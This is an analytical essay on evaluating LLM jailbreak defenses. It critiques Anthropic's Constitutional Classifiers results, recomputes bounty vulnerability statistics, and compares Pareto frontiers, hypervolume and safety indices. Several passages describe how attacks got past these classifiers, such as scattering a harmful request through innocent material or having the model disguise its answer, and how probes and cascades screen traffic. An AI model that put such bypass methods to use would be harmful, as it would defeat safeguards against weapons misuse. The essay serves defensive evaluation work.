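Different classifiers' curves often cross. In the 1998 study, Provost and colleagues trained several kinds of classifier on each of ten standard datasets, and a single classifier had the best curve throughout on only one dataset. Provost and Fawcett also cite Andrew Bradley's results on six medical datasets, where no classifier had the best curve throughout. As *ROC vs. Accuracy vs. AROC* points out, the drawback of comparing two curves is that it is not always obvious which is better.

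### Four ways to flatter a defense

Researchers can tune a setting on the same attacks they use for the final score. Suppose 20 versions of a filter each let through 5% of attacks, and a researcher tests every version on 200 attack prompts and publishes the best result. If the results were independent, the best version would typically seem to let through about 2.5%, half the true rate. Versions of one filter tend to fail on the same prompts, which reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Choosing the setting on one set of attacks and reporting the score on another would avoid this error.

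Another way to cherry-pick is to report each measure from a different setting. G can catch 95% of harmful messages at one setting and block as few as 0.1% of harmless ones at another, but no single setting does both.

A weak baseline can flatter a defense too, as can a favorable cost indicator or privacy parameter.

Testers can also stop at a convenient budget. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a week-long public demo in which anybody could try to get a guarded version of Claude to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. If the demo had ended after five days, the same classifiers would have had a perfect record. Anthropic ran the full week and published the failures, along with an estimate that 339 serious participants spent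 about 3,700 hours on the attempt.

### The 2025 classifiers: one abstract, two systems

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Language models generated harmful and harmless examples from this list, and Anthropic trained two classifiers on them. One checks the user's message. The other checks Claude's answer as Claude writes it, estimating at every token whether the complete answer will be harmful, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through without making other users wait.

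The paper's abstract mentions over 3,000 hours of human attacks without a universal jailbreak, a 0.38% increase in refusals, and 23.7% overhead. A hurried reader could easily take these as facts about one system, but they come from two:

| | System that people attacked | System with the low costs |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden topics | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | Chemical weapons |
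| Classifiers based on | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model |
| Test of robustness | 183 active participants, about 4,700 hours | Automated, with a fixed set of jailbreaks |
| Result | No report answered all ten questions, even at half the detail of an unguarded model | Attack success fell from 86% to 4.4% |
| Refusals | About 44% of ordinary traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
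| Overhead | High | 23.7% |

In their abstract, Sharma and colleagues call the attacked classifiers "early" and those that refuse less "enhanced", and in the paper they describe the 44% refusal rate as impractically high. A filter that refuses 44% of ordinary traffic is at a very different operating point from one that adds 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, so thousands of hours spent attacking the first system provide little evidence of the second's robustness.

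The paper partly links them. The researchers ran a sample of the human attackers' prompts against several systems. About 14% succeeded against Claude with only its usual safety training, and 0.5% succeeded against the system those attackers had targeted. An improved version, which also covered CBRN weapons, did better still while refusing about 1.74% of production traffic. The improved version therefore seems to be a real advance and not just a looser threshold. However, as Sharma and colleagues warn, the prompts were static attacks that nobody had designed to beat it.

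The chemical weapons system is an example of choosing a threshold sensibly. Sharma and colleagues tried combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and picked the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. On WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, the limits were an increase of 0.5 points for longer conversations and a rate of 5% for single messages. On OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, the limit was an increase of 5 points. This approach is known in statistics as the Neyman-Pearson criterion, which maximizes the true-positive rate under a cap on the false-positive rate. It requires the developer to decide how many false positives are acceptable for users before seeing how robust the filter will be.

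The 0.38-point increase in the refusal rate amounts to about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic reported that it was not statistically significant. Refusals rose more noticeably on questions about chemistry.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's researchers then found new ways around the 2025 design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that scatter a harmful request through innocent material, and others that make the model disguise its answer. Both work because one classifier sees only the question and the other sees only the answer. Attacks like these also make the model less capable. One lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 32%, and another lowered it to 49%. The gap between those scores worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find a version that reduces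 the model's capability less.

The remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It used 50% more compute than the previous generation's two classifiers.

To reduce the cost, they built a two-stage cascade like OpenAI's, with a small classifier that sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The small classifier can afford many false alarms, since an alarm leads only to a closer look. It costs about a third as much to run as the larger one, and about 10% of traffic goes on to the larger one. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is therefore

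1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43

and the small classifier accounts for about 77% of that, which matches the published share. The cascade cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier, but updating the larger classifier and its software had already cut costs by a factor of 3. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for screening. Someone who credited the whole 5.4 to the cascade design would be comparing a new model with an old one.

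The last step was to replace the small classifier with an activation probe. As Claude processes a token, it calculates a long list of intermediate numbers called activations. The probe turns them into a suspicion score with a single weighted sum:

zₜ = w · aₜ + b

Here aₜ is the list of activations at token t, and w and b are numbers learned in training. Because Claude has already calculated the activations, the probe needs very little extra arithmetic. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

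Two changes to the training made the probe much more robust. The researchers averaged its score over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word would not trigger an alarm. They also gave each position in the text a weight in the training:

weight at t = exp(z̄ₜ) / (sum of exp(z̄) over all positions)

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score. The label "harmful" applies to a whole exchange, but many harmful exchanges begin innocently. With equal weights, training would push the probe to become suspicious of innocent openings. This formula puts most of the weight on the positions where the probe is most suspicious, so it can treat the opening as harmless without a large penalty. A false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large weight too, which suits a filter that cuts off everything after its first alarm.

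The best results came from combining the probe with a separate classifier. Their scores on jailbreaks were less closely correlated than those of two separate classifiers, so one could catch some attacks that the other missed. The combined score is

z = α × z(probe) + (1 − α) × z(classifier)

Cunningham and colleagues tuned α for each pair on the test set, choosing the value that minimized attack success. They disclose this and show that setting α to 0.5 would have worked nearly as well for the probe and the classifier. With one number to tune and about 7,000 test exchanges, the resulting error is probably small. The production system uses α = 0.55.

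### A curve at a fixed refusal rate

Cunningham and colleagues plotted a trade-off curve of attack success against compute by varying a routing threshold, while holding refusals at 0.1% on WildChat. In their system, a probe scores every exchange and sends those above the threshold to a separate classifier. Raising the threshold saves compute because fewer exchanges reach the classifier, which uses nearly all of the system's compute.

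The comparison is well matched because no configuration could look robust just by refusing more. On the data tested, a combination of the probe and the classifier let through fewer attacks than the classifier alone and used a hundredth of the compute.

The curve covers only static attacks, although these came from human testers. Methods with the same refusal rate on WildChat can also refuse some groups of users at different rates. At the same 0.1% rate, the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so a chemist might prefer a different point from the one that looks best on the plot.

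The hundredfold saving also comes from a different operating point than the system Anthropic later tested with human attackers. In production, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. If those exchanges are of average length, this uses about 18 times less compute than running the classifier on everything, not 100 times less. Quoting the hundredfold saving next to the human test results would combine figures from two operating points.

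### Does the new system dominate the old ones?

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems on three measures, and lower is better on all of them. "Serious vulnerabilities" are attacks that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Compute for safeguards (previous generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per thousand attack queries | Production traffic refused |
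|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The cascade dominates the exchange classifier because it is better on all three measures. The differences in vulnerabilities and refusals are tiny, but the cascade costs less than a fifth as much. Both the cascade and the production system dominate the previous generation.

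Neither of those two dominates the other. The production system uses an eighth of the cascade's compute and has a lower measured vulnerability rate, but it refuses 0.050% of traffic instead of 0.036%. Both are therefore on the frontier. (The production system doesn't dominate the exchange classifier either, for the same reason.)

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the production system has the best trade-off, which depends on a reasonable judgment about how much refusals matter. The production system refuses 140 more requests per million than the cascade. If the previous generation's overhead was close to the 23.7% reported in 2025, the cascade would add about 6.6% to the cost of running the model and the production system about 0.8%. Most operators would accept the extra refusals for that saving. An operator whose customers are mainly biologists might not, particularly since the probe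 is more likely to flag scientific requests.

The refusal rates also come from different traffic. The production system's 0.050% comes from a month-long shadow deployment, in which the classifiers scored real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without affecting users. The earlier systems guarded other models at other times. Some of the refused requests may also have been real attacks that should be refused.

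A matched comparison would settle much of this. The researchers could raise the production system's blocking threshold until it refused 0.036% of the same traffic as the cascade, then measure how many more attacks got through. If the production system were still at least as robust as the cascade, it would dominate the cascade.

### Which previous generation?

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the production system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers. The comparison is with the 0.38% from 2025. But the two papers contain at least four refusal rates for earlier Constitutional Classifiers, and each gives a different drop:

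| Earlier refusal rate | What it describes | Drop to 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | The 2025 system that people attacked | 99.9% |
| 1.74% | The improved 2025 version for CBRN weapons | 97% |
| 0.38% | The increase caused by the 2025 system for chemical weapons | 87% |
| 0.073% | The previous-generation system that Cunningham and colleagues built for comparison | 32% |

The last baseline is the fairest. That system covers CBRN weapons, as the production system does, and the same team measured its refusals on production traffic. The 0.38% comes from a small sample and concerns only chemical weapons. It also measures the increase in refusals over the unguarded model, whereas the 0.05% is the share of traffic that the classifiers flagged. The 0.38% is an understandable choice because it was the best-known published figure, but the paper that reports the 0.05% also includes the much closer baseline,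 and most of the improvement disappears when that one is used.

The compute savings have a similar problem. The abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a 40-fold reduction relative to "our baseline exchange classifier", which used more compute than the system it replaced. Compared with the previous generation, the reduction is about 29-fold (100/3.5), which is still impressive. Readers can work this out from the table, but the qualification is easy to lose. For example, United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent* describes the 40-fold reduction as a comparison with "previous Constitutional Classifiers" and reports that false positives fell from 0.38%.

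Anthropic also says the production system adds roughly 1% to compute if applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic. The system it tested guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, which takes less compute to run, so the same safeguards would presumably add a larger percentage there.

### One success in 198,000 attempts

The production system's robustness estimate is based on very few events. In the bounty programs, which paid people to find weaknesses, testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the previous generation and one in the production system, but they made far fewer attempts against the production system.

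To see how much such counts can vary by chance, assume that every query has the same small probability λ of revealing a vulnerability. The number found in n queries then follows a Poisson distribution:

Pr(k found) = e^(−λn) × (λn)^k / k!

An exact 95% interval leaves out any rate that would make a count as low as the observed one, or as high, less than 2.5% likely. These are the intervals for the published counts:

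| System | Vulnerabilities found | Queries | Rate per thousand | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The production system's interval contains the measured rate of every other system. If the production system were as easy to break as the previous generation, testers would have expected to find about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, so finding only one is not very surprising.

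A direct comparison takes the 14 vulnerabilities from both systems together. If the systems were equally robust, each vulnerability would have a 22% chance of belonging to the production system, since that system received 22% of the queries (198,000 of 893,000). The probability that it would have at most one of the 14 is

0.778¹⁴ + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778¹³ ≈ 0.15

If the two systems were equally robust, a gap at least this favorable to the production system would therefore appear about 15% of the time by chance, which is above the usual 5% cutoff. This doesn't show that the systems are equally robust, and the best single guess is still that the production system is better. But the true improvement could be much larger than the table's 3.7-fold figure, or there could be none.

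The ranking of the newer systems is even more fragile. If the team had found one more vulnerability in the production system, its rate would have been 0.0101, worse than both the cascade's and the exchange classifier's. Equal testing would have made the comparison with the previous generation much more informative. If the team had continued to 695,000 queries and found four vulnerabilities in total, the same calculation would have given about 2%.

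Pooling the three newer systems gives 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries and lowers the probability of getting a result that good by luck to about 4.5%. This supports the idea that reading questions and answers together makes jailbreaks harder to find. But choosing to pool after seeing the results is another way of picking a favorable comparison, so the pooled result should be treated as weak evidence.

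The formula also understates the uncertainty because queries are not independent. One skilled tester may send thousands of them and then find several weaknesses in a row. The query count also depends partly on the defense, because it includes only testers whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time. The researchers meant to leave out people using the free access for other purposes, but this rule could also exclude a tester whose attacks rarely set off the classifiers.

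The tests also changed between systems. Starting with the cascade, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for partial ones, and replaced four of the eight questions. It also gave testers the old questions with their grading criteria and stopped charging their queries against a limited credit. Larger rewards and more information should make vulnerabilities easier to find, but free queries may lead testers to send more careless ones, which would lower the rate of vulnerabilities found per thousand queries even if the defense hadn't changed. It is not known which effect was larger.

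The guarded model also changed. It was Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the previous generation, Opus 4 for the exchange classifier and cascade, and then Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the change to Opus 4 matters much, because the 2025 results suggest that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

The cascade and the production system were tested under the same revised rules, so comparing them avoids most of these problems. The cascade's count is five in 569,000, and the production system's is one in 198,000. If the two were equally robust, a result at least this favorable to the production system would occur about half the time. The bounty results therefore give no real reason to think the production system is more robust.

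As other evidence, Cunningham and colleagues report that the one vulnerability in the production system took 30 hours to find, the longest minimum discovery time of any system. But the minimum tends to fall as the number of discoveries rises, which favors a system with only one. The production system's average discovery time, also 30 hours, is slightly worse than the cascade's 33. Cunningham and colleagues caution that measures other than the vulnerability rate depend more heavily on the amount of testing.

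Testers in the production system's bounty program found no universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. In the previous generation, four attacks had elicited answers to all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. At that rate, testers would have expected about 1.1 such attacks in 198,000 queries, and would have found none about a third of the time. The evidence from static attacks is statistically stronger because it rests on thousands of exchanges, and it supports combining the probe with a classifier. However, it can't show how well either would work against an attacker who adapts.

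Together, these results make it likely that the new design is more robust than the 2025 one, although none is convincing alone. They are also unusually easy to check, because Cunningham and colleagues tested with people as well as static prompts, reported three measures side by side, and published the counts behind their rates. Without those counts, nobody outside Anthropic could have calculated the intervals.

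The vulnerability rates also leave out a failure disclosed in a footnote. In the cascade's bounty program, no attack got answers to all eight questions that were as detailed as an unguarded model's. But experts working outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The cascade's published rate of 0.00878 counts only attacks found in the bounty program.

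## Comparing frontiers and reducing them to one number

Anthropic's cascade and its production system are each a single operating point, and neither dominates the other. The comparison gets harder when each defense has a curve of settings, because the curves can cross. A researcher can then compare the defenses at one matched point, average over a range of settings, or reduce each curve to a number. Each method ranks the defenses, but the ranking can depend on a choice that experiments can't settle.

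### When two frontiers cross

When the invented filters G and H both block 0.1% of harmless messages, H catches 60% of harmful ones and G catches 40%. When both block 1%, each catches 75%. At 5%, G catches 95% and H catches 82%.

A matched comparison is the simplest way to choose. An operator who can tolerate blocking only 0.1% of harmless messages should pick H, regardless of the rest of the curves. But the operator's limit may change. Provost and Fawcett show three classifiers with a different winner under each of three false-positive limits, and for that reason they call a system built around a single winner brittle. A researcher writing for many operators needs several matched points or a range.

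An average over a range also depends on the scale of the axis. Suppose the researcher joins each filter's three points with straight lines and averages from 0.1% to 5%. G then catches an average of 80% of harmful messages and H catches 76%. On a logarithmic axis, where the step from 0.1% to 1% takes up as much room as the step from 1% to 10%, H averages 72% and G 69%. The order changes because limits above 1%, where G is better, take up four-fifths of the ordinary axis but less than half of the logarithmic one. So the researcher has to state the axis as well as the range.

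Averaging each measure separately is worse. Li, Chen and Yao (2020), in *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?*, reviewed 95 studies that used automated search to find trade-offs in software design. They warn that simple statistics such as the mean of each measure can favor a set of options that nobody would prefer. For example, suppose one defense has three settings, with overhead and attack success of (0%, 100%), (10%, 10%) and (100%, 0%), and a rival has one setting, at (20%, 20%). The rival has the better average on each measure, 20% compared with about 37%, but the first defense's middle setting beats it on both.

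### Hypervolume

Hypervolume avoids that mistake. The researcher picks a reference point r, which is worse than the options on every measure, and calculates how much of the space between the options and r at least one option dominates. For a set S of options,

HV(S) = volume of all points x such that, for some a in S, aᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ rᵢ on every measure i

Larger is better. With two measures and one option, this is the area of a rectangle, (r₁ − a₁) × (r₂ − a₂). Suppose option A has 10% overhead and 60% attack success, while option B has 60% overhead and 5% attack success. (Both are invented.)

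| Reference point (overhead, attack success) | Hypervolume of A | Hypervolume of B |
|---|---|---|
| (100%, 100%) | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 |
| (80%, 100%) | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 |

B wins with the first reference point and A wins with the second, although neither option has changed. The winner switches at an overhead limit of about 96%. Overhead has no maximum (SmoothLLM's exceeded 480% in one test), so 100% is not a natural limit. With a limit of 500%, B's score would be more than twice A's.

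A frontier that contains both options has a hypervolume of 0.58 at the first reference point. This is less than 0.36 + 0.38 because the two rectangles overlap by 0.16.

If one frontier matches or beats another everywhere and is better somewhere, it also has the larger hypervolume, provided the reference point is far enough out. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020) reports that only indicators based on hypervolume are known to have this useful property. Among such reference points, the choice can change the winner only when each frontier is better somewhere, which is when people most want a single number. Changing units doesn't affect the winner, since measuring overhead in fractions instead of percentages multiplies every hypervolume by the same number.

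The reference point also affects which shape of frontier scores higher. Li, Chen and Yao compare a set of two extreme options, (0, 5) and (5, 0), with a set of four moderate ones, (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1). The moderate set scores higher with the reference point at (6, 6), 19 to 11, but the extreme set scores higher with it at (11, 11), 96 to 94. A distant reference point therefore favors defenses that are excellent on one measure and poor on another.

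Researchers have a common rule for placing the reference point, which *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) describes. On each measure, take the worst value on the combined frontier and go a tenth of the frontier's range beyond it:

rᵢ = maxᵢ + (maxᵢ − minᵢ) / 10

This makes it harder to pick a convenient reference point, but it works poorly when there are only a few defenses to compare. With two options on the frontier, the rule always produces a tie, whatever their values. For A and B, both hypervolumes are 0.03. Adding a third option breaks the tie for reasons unrelated to A or B. If the researcher includes an undefended model with no overhead and 90% attack success, A's hypervolume is almost four times B's. If the researcher instead adds a defense with 80% overhead and 4% attack success, B's is almost four times A's.

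For safety, it is better to put the reference point at the worst values an operator would accept. An option worse than this point on any measure adds nothing to the hypervolume, so the number covers only settings that somebody might use. Setting these limits still takes judgment, but it is judgment about overhead and attacks, which a reader can dispute.

### Mixing two settings at random

An operator with two settings can create others by choosing between them at random. Provost and Fawcett prove this for classifiers. For each input, the system flips a weighted coin to choose which classifier to use. The system's true-positive and false-positive rates then lie on the straight line between the two classifiers' points, and the weight of the coin determines where. The best results from mixing therefore form the convex hull, the outline a string would make if pulled tight around the points.

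Kapoor and colleagues used this argument to leave a single GPT-4 call off their frontier of coding agents, although no agent in their test dominated it. The call cost $1.93 and scored 89.6%. For the same cost, an operator could use warming on 76% of problems and escalation on the rest, for an expected score of 91.2%. Allowing mixtures also raises hypervolume, from 0.58 to 0.72 at the first reference point if A and B are the only options.

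Overhead and refusals average out in the same way for a defense, and so does attack success if each attacker gets one attempt. With repeated attempts it doesn't. Suppose a strict setting lets through 1% of attempts and a lax one lets through 20%, each attempt is independent, and the system uses each setting half the time:

| | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Strict setting | 1% | 9.6% |
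| Lax setting | 20% | 89.3% |
| Average of the two rows above | 10.5% | 49.4% |
| Fresh random choice at every attempt | 10.5% | 67.0% |

The last figure is 1 − (1 − 0.105)¹⁰. Drawing a straight line between the two settings' success rates at ten attempts would give 49.4% for the mixture, but the mixture lets through 67.0% of attackers. An attacker who meets the strict setting loses only one attempt and will probably meet the lax one soon. The curve 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ flattens as p rises, so for any two settings the success rate at the average p is at least the average of the two success rates. With 100 attempts, the straight line gives 82%, while the mixture lets through nearly 100%.

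The operator could instead assign each attacker to one setting permanently. Success after ten attempts then does average 49.4%, with 9.6% for half of the attackers and 89.3% for the other half. But the operator doesn't know who the attackers are, so it has to assign settings to accounts, and an attacker can open more than one. Splitting ten attempts between two accounts raises the success rate to 59%, and using ten accounts brings it back to 67%. Attackers may also learn which setting they have by sending borderline requests. Half of the honest users, too, permanently get the strict setting and its extra refusals.

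An average over attackers is also a poor measure when one success can do great harm. If 20 people try, the chance that all of them get the strict setting is about one in a million.

Researchers have found different conditions under which randomness can help a defender. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proves that for any fixed classifier, some randomized classifier does better against a worst-case attack. Its method pairs a classifier with a second one trained to withstand the best attack on the first. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) notes that such guarantees assume the attacker doesn't also randomize.

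Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, study people who alter their applications to get past a classifier, such as one a bank uses to screen loan applicants. The bank announces two decision trees (simple sets of yes-or-no rules) and picks one at random for each applicant. Some applicants can satisfy either tree but not both, so they get through only half the time. Others decide that a half chance isn't worth the effort. On three datasets, at the cost of cheating where mixing helped most, the best pair of trees they found was 8 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the best single tree. When the cost was very low or very high, mixing made no difference.

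They also tested keeping a single tree secret. On credit card fraud data, this at first worked at least as well as the mixture, but it fell behind before applicants had pooled 100 decisions. The mixture kept its advantage because it had no hidden tree for applicants to discover.

Neither condition that helped the bank holds for the filter above. Each applicant gets one decision, but a jailbreaker can usually try again, and an attack that works against one of two equally likely defenses gets through within five attempts 97% of the time. The trees also had different weaknesses, whereas any message that passes the filter's strict threshold also passes its lax one. To benefit from randomness, an operator should mix defenses that fail on different attacks and test the mixture itself with as many attempts as real attackers get.

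### Three scores in current use

Many published scores combine a few measurements directly, without computing a frontier. One example is the Safety Index, which Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched on December 1, 2026. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, giving more weight to refusals. The data come from four public evaluations, including versions of FORTRESS and OR-Bench, and a new test of common adversarial techniques.

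Artificial Analysis included harmless requests so that a model couldn't come first by refusing everything, but how well this works depends on the formula. An arithmetic mean with 70% of the weight on refusals (an invented figure) would still give such a model 70 out of 100, while a harmonic mean would give it zero. Under the same arithmetic mean, a model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones scores 84.5, the same as a model that refuses 80% and answers 95%. Few operators would consider the two interchangeable, because the first refuses eight times as many harmless requests and the second helps with four times as many harmful ones.

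The extra weight on refusals is easier to defend here than in general, because the index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as offensive hacking and weapons of mass destruction. By design, it leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends on judgment or context. It also leaves out compute and latency, and a score for resistance to common attack techniques doesn't show how risk grows with the attacker's budget. Artificial Analysis plans to add more sophisticated attacks.

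The index also compares different kinds of systems. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' services and runs open-weight models locally without safety filters. This reasonably represents what a motivated attacker would face, but it doesn't measure how safe an open-weight model would be behind a company's own filter.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, measures something else. Its Resilience Gap is

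gap = safety score without attacks − safety score under attack

MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports that a standard set of jailbreaks lowered the average safety score of 39 text models by 19.81 percentage points, and 35 of them received a lower safety grade. For five models that also read images, the average drop was 25.27 points. The same automated judge grades responses with and without the jailbreaks, so a judge that is consistently too strict or too lenient should distort the drop less than either score.

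The gap shows clearly that ordinary safety tests overstate how models behave under attack. As a way to rank models it can mislead badly, as these invented results show:

| Model | Safety without attacks | Safety under attack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95% | 75% | 20 points |
| Q | 50% | 45% | 5 points |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Helps with everything | 0% | 0% | 0 |

P is safer than Q in both tests, but its gap is four times as large. The two useless models tie for first place. A model can get a small gap by being unsafe to begin with, and the gap leaves out over-refusal, overhead and the attacker's budget. Readers need both of the original scores next to the gap.

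According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a good grade on the baseline test for text models means that a system appears no riskier than a reference group of currently available models, not that the system is safe. The test uses single artificial prompts, and MLCommons describes its uncertainty as substantial.

Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Libra-Leaderboard*, rank models on safety and general capability. They first considered two standard formulas, the average and the root mean square, and rejected both because a model could score well by excelling at one thing. They chose the distance from a perfect model instead:

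score = 1 − √(((1 − x)² + (1 − y)²) / 2)

Here x is safety and y is capability, both from 0 to 1. These invented models show the difference:

| Model | Safety | Capability | Average | Root mean square | Libra score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Balanced | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The formula's effective weights on safety and capability change from model to model, although it appears to treat the two equally. A small improvement in safety counts in proportion to 1 − x, and a small improvement in capability in proportion to 1 − y. For the lopsided model, a point of capability therefore counts five times as much as a point of safety. The formula favors balance, a preference not every operator shares. The developer of a very safe but weak model can climb the leaderboard most easily by working only on capability, which may suit a chatbot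 company but not a laboratory worried about weapons.

The safety score is itself an average over 57 datasets, some of which test over-refusal. Claude 3.5 Haiku came first with an average of 0.90 but scored only 0.25 on resisting attempts to extract its hidden instructions. An operator with confidential instructions would care more about the 0.25. *Libra-Leaderboard* lets users sort by any individual measure, including this one. Like the other two scores, the safety score leaves out the cost of running a defense and how much effort the attacker made.

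### What the case for single scores gets right

People who publish single scores have good reasons. A hospital has to buy one chatbot, and a regulator has to approve a model or reject it, so both have to get from a curve to a single decision.

They do need a rule for choosing, but it doesn't have to be a formula that adds up all the measures. Li, Chen and Yao recommend first discarding options that fail a hard requirement and then comparing the rest. In one of their examples, a service must be available at least 95% of the time, and good results on other measures can't make up for falling short. If a buyer will accept at most 10% attack success, only B of the two options above remains, and the buyer needs no weights or reference point. This works only for buyers who know their requirements. A small company without security staff may not know them, and a default score from an independent organization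 will probably serve it better than a table it can't interpret.

A fixed index also keeps developers from picking their own axes. Kapoor and colleagues describe a chart that the AI company Mistral published with its model Mixtral 8x22B. The chart used active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token, as a proxy for cost. By that measure, the older Mixtral 8x7B seemed to cost about as much as Llama 2 13B, but one provider charged twice as much for it. Kapoor and colleagues warn that if every developer chose a flattering proxy, comparing models on several measures would lose its value. This is a fair criticism of frontiers, but somebody independent can fix the axes, which is no harder than fixing the weights in an index.

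The extra testing that a frontier requires is a harder objection to answer. Testing five thresholds against four attacks at three budgets takes 60 runs, while a single score can come from one. Testers can avoid much of this work. For most attacks, a run of up to 100 attempts also gives the success rate at every smaller budget, as long as the tester records the attempt on which each attack first succeeded. If a filter produces a suspicion score, the tester can store the scores and apply every threshold later. Provost and Fawcett give a procedure for drawing a whole ROC curve in one pass through the sorted scores.

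But stored scores can't show how an adaptive attacker would respond to a different threshold, and human testing has to be repeated at each one. Anthropic's testers found only one serious vulnerability in the production system, so spreading their queries over five thresholds would have left too few at each to tell the thresholds apart. When tests take this much effort, it makes sense to concentrate them on the setting the developer plans to use and to explore nearby settings with static attacks, which are easier to run.

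Critics of frontiers are also right that plots become unreadable as measures are added. Li, Chen and Yao point out that scatter plots work well only for two measures and become impossible at four. Dominance also rules out fewer options as the number of measures grows. If ten defenses had random, unrelated results, an average of 2.9 would be on the frontier with two measures, 5.1 with three and 6.9 with four. A frontier that includes seven of ten defenses does little to help a reader choose. Hypervolume still gives a number, but it needs a limit for every measure, and its computation time grows exponentially with the number of measures. A more practical solution is to turn all but two measures into requirements and plot those two. For example, a readable plot could show overhead against attack success for only the defenses that refuse less than 1% of harmless requests.

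The most serious objection is that a frontier can make weak safeguards look respectable. A frontier presents safety as something to trade for speed or convenience. A developer could often truthfully call even an undefended model "Pareto-efficient". The people harmed by an attack may not be the developer's customers, so their losses don't appear on either axis.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the cost of breaking four leading models varied more than a hundredfold. It argues that an attacker who fails against one model will try others. Overall security therefore depends heavily on the weakest capable model that attackers can reach. A developer who accepts weaker safeguards in exchange for lower costs imposes that tradeoff on everyone, which is a good argument for a fixed minimum standard.

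FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards lists attacks that a leading model should withstand. It requires only defenses that competing developers already use, so a developer who falls short can't easily claim that the standard is impossible to meet. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. RAND, a research organization, reviewed security rules in other dangerous industries, including nuclear, chemical and health care. It found that oversight bodies had imposed common standards because they believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards.

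A minimum standard is still a test with a pass mark, so it can fail in the same ways as other single scores. It needs a stated budget for the attacker, a limit on over-refusal and a list of attacks that changes over time. FAR.AI says that it will raise the standard as attacks and defenses evolve and that passing doesn't certify a model as secure.

It is also unclear where the minimum should be. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, compare them across models, or decide how much stronger they should become as models grow more capable. A model that can barely explain high school biology needs less protection than one that could guide a novice through a dangerous experiment. A sensible minimum would therefore rise with capability, and a frontier would help compare the defenses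 that meet that minimum.

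## What a paper should report, and what benchmarks report now

A minimum standard works only if developers measure their safeguards the same way. Several benchmarks already report detection, false alarms and cost together, which is most of the data needed for a frontier, but they don't yet report the attacker's budget.

### Thirty-three filters on four measures

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems, from 17 developers, that screen messages to and from a chatbot. Some are specialized filters such as Llama Guard. Others are general models such as GPT-5.4, which the researchers asked whether a message was harmful. For each system, they measured the share of harmful messages it caught, the share of harmless ones it flagged, the time it took and what it cost. They reported the four measures separately because a combined score would hide which system suits a particular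 limit on waiting time.

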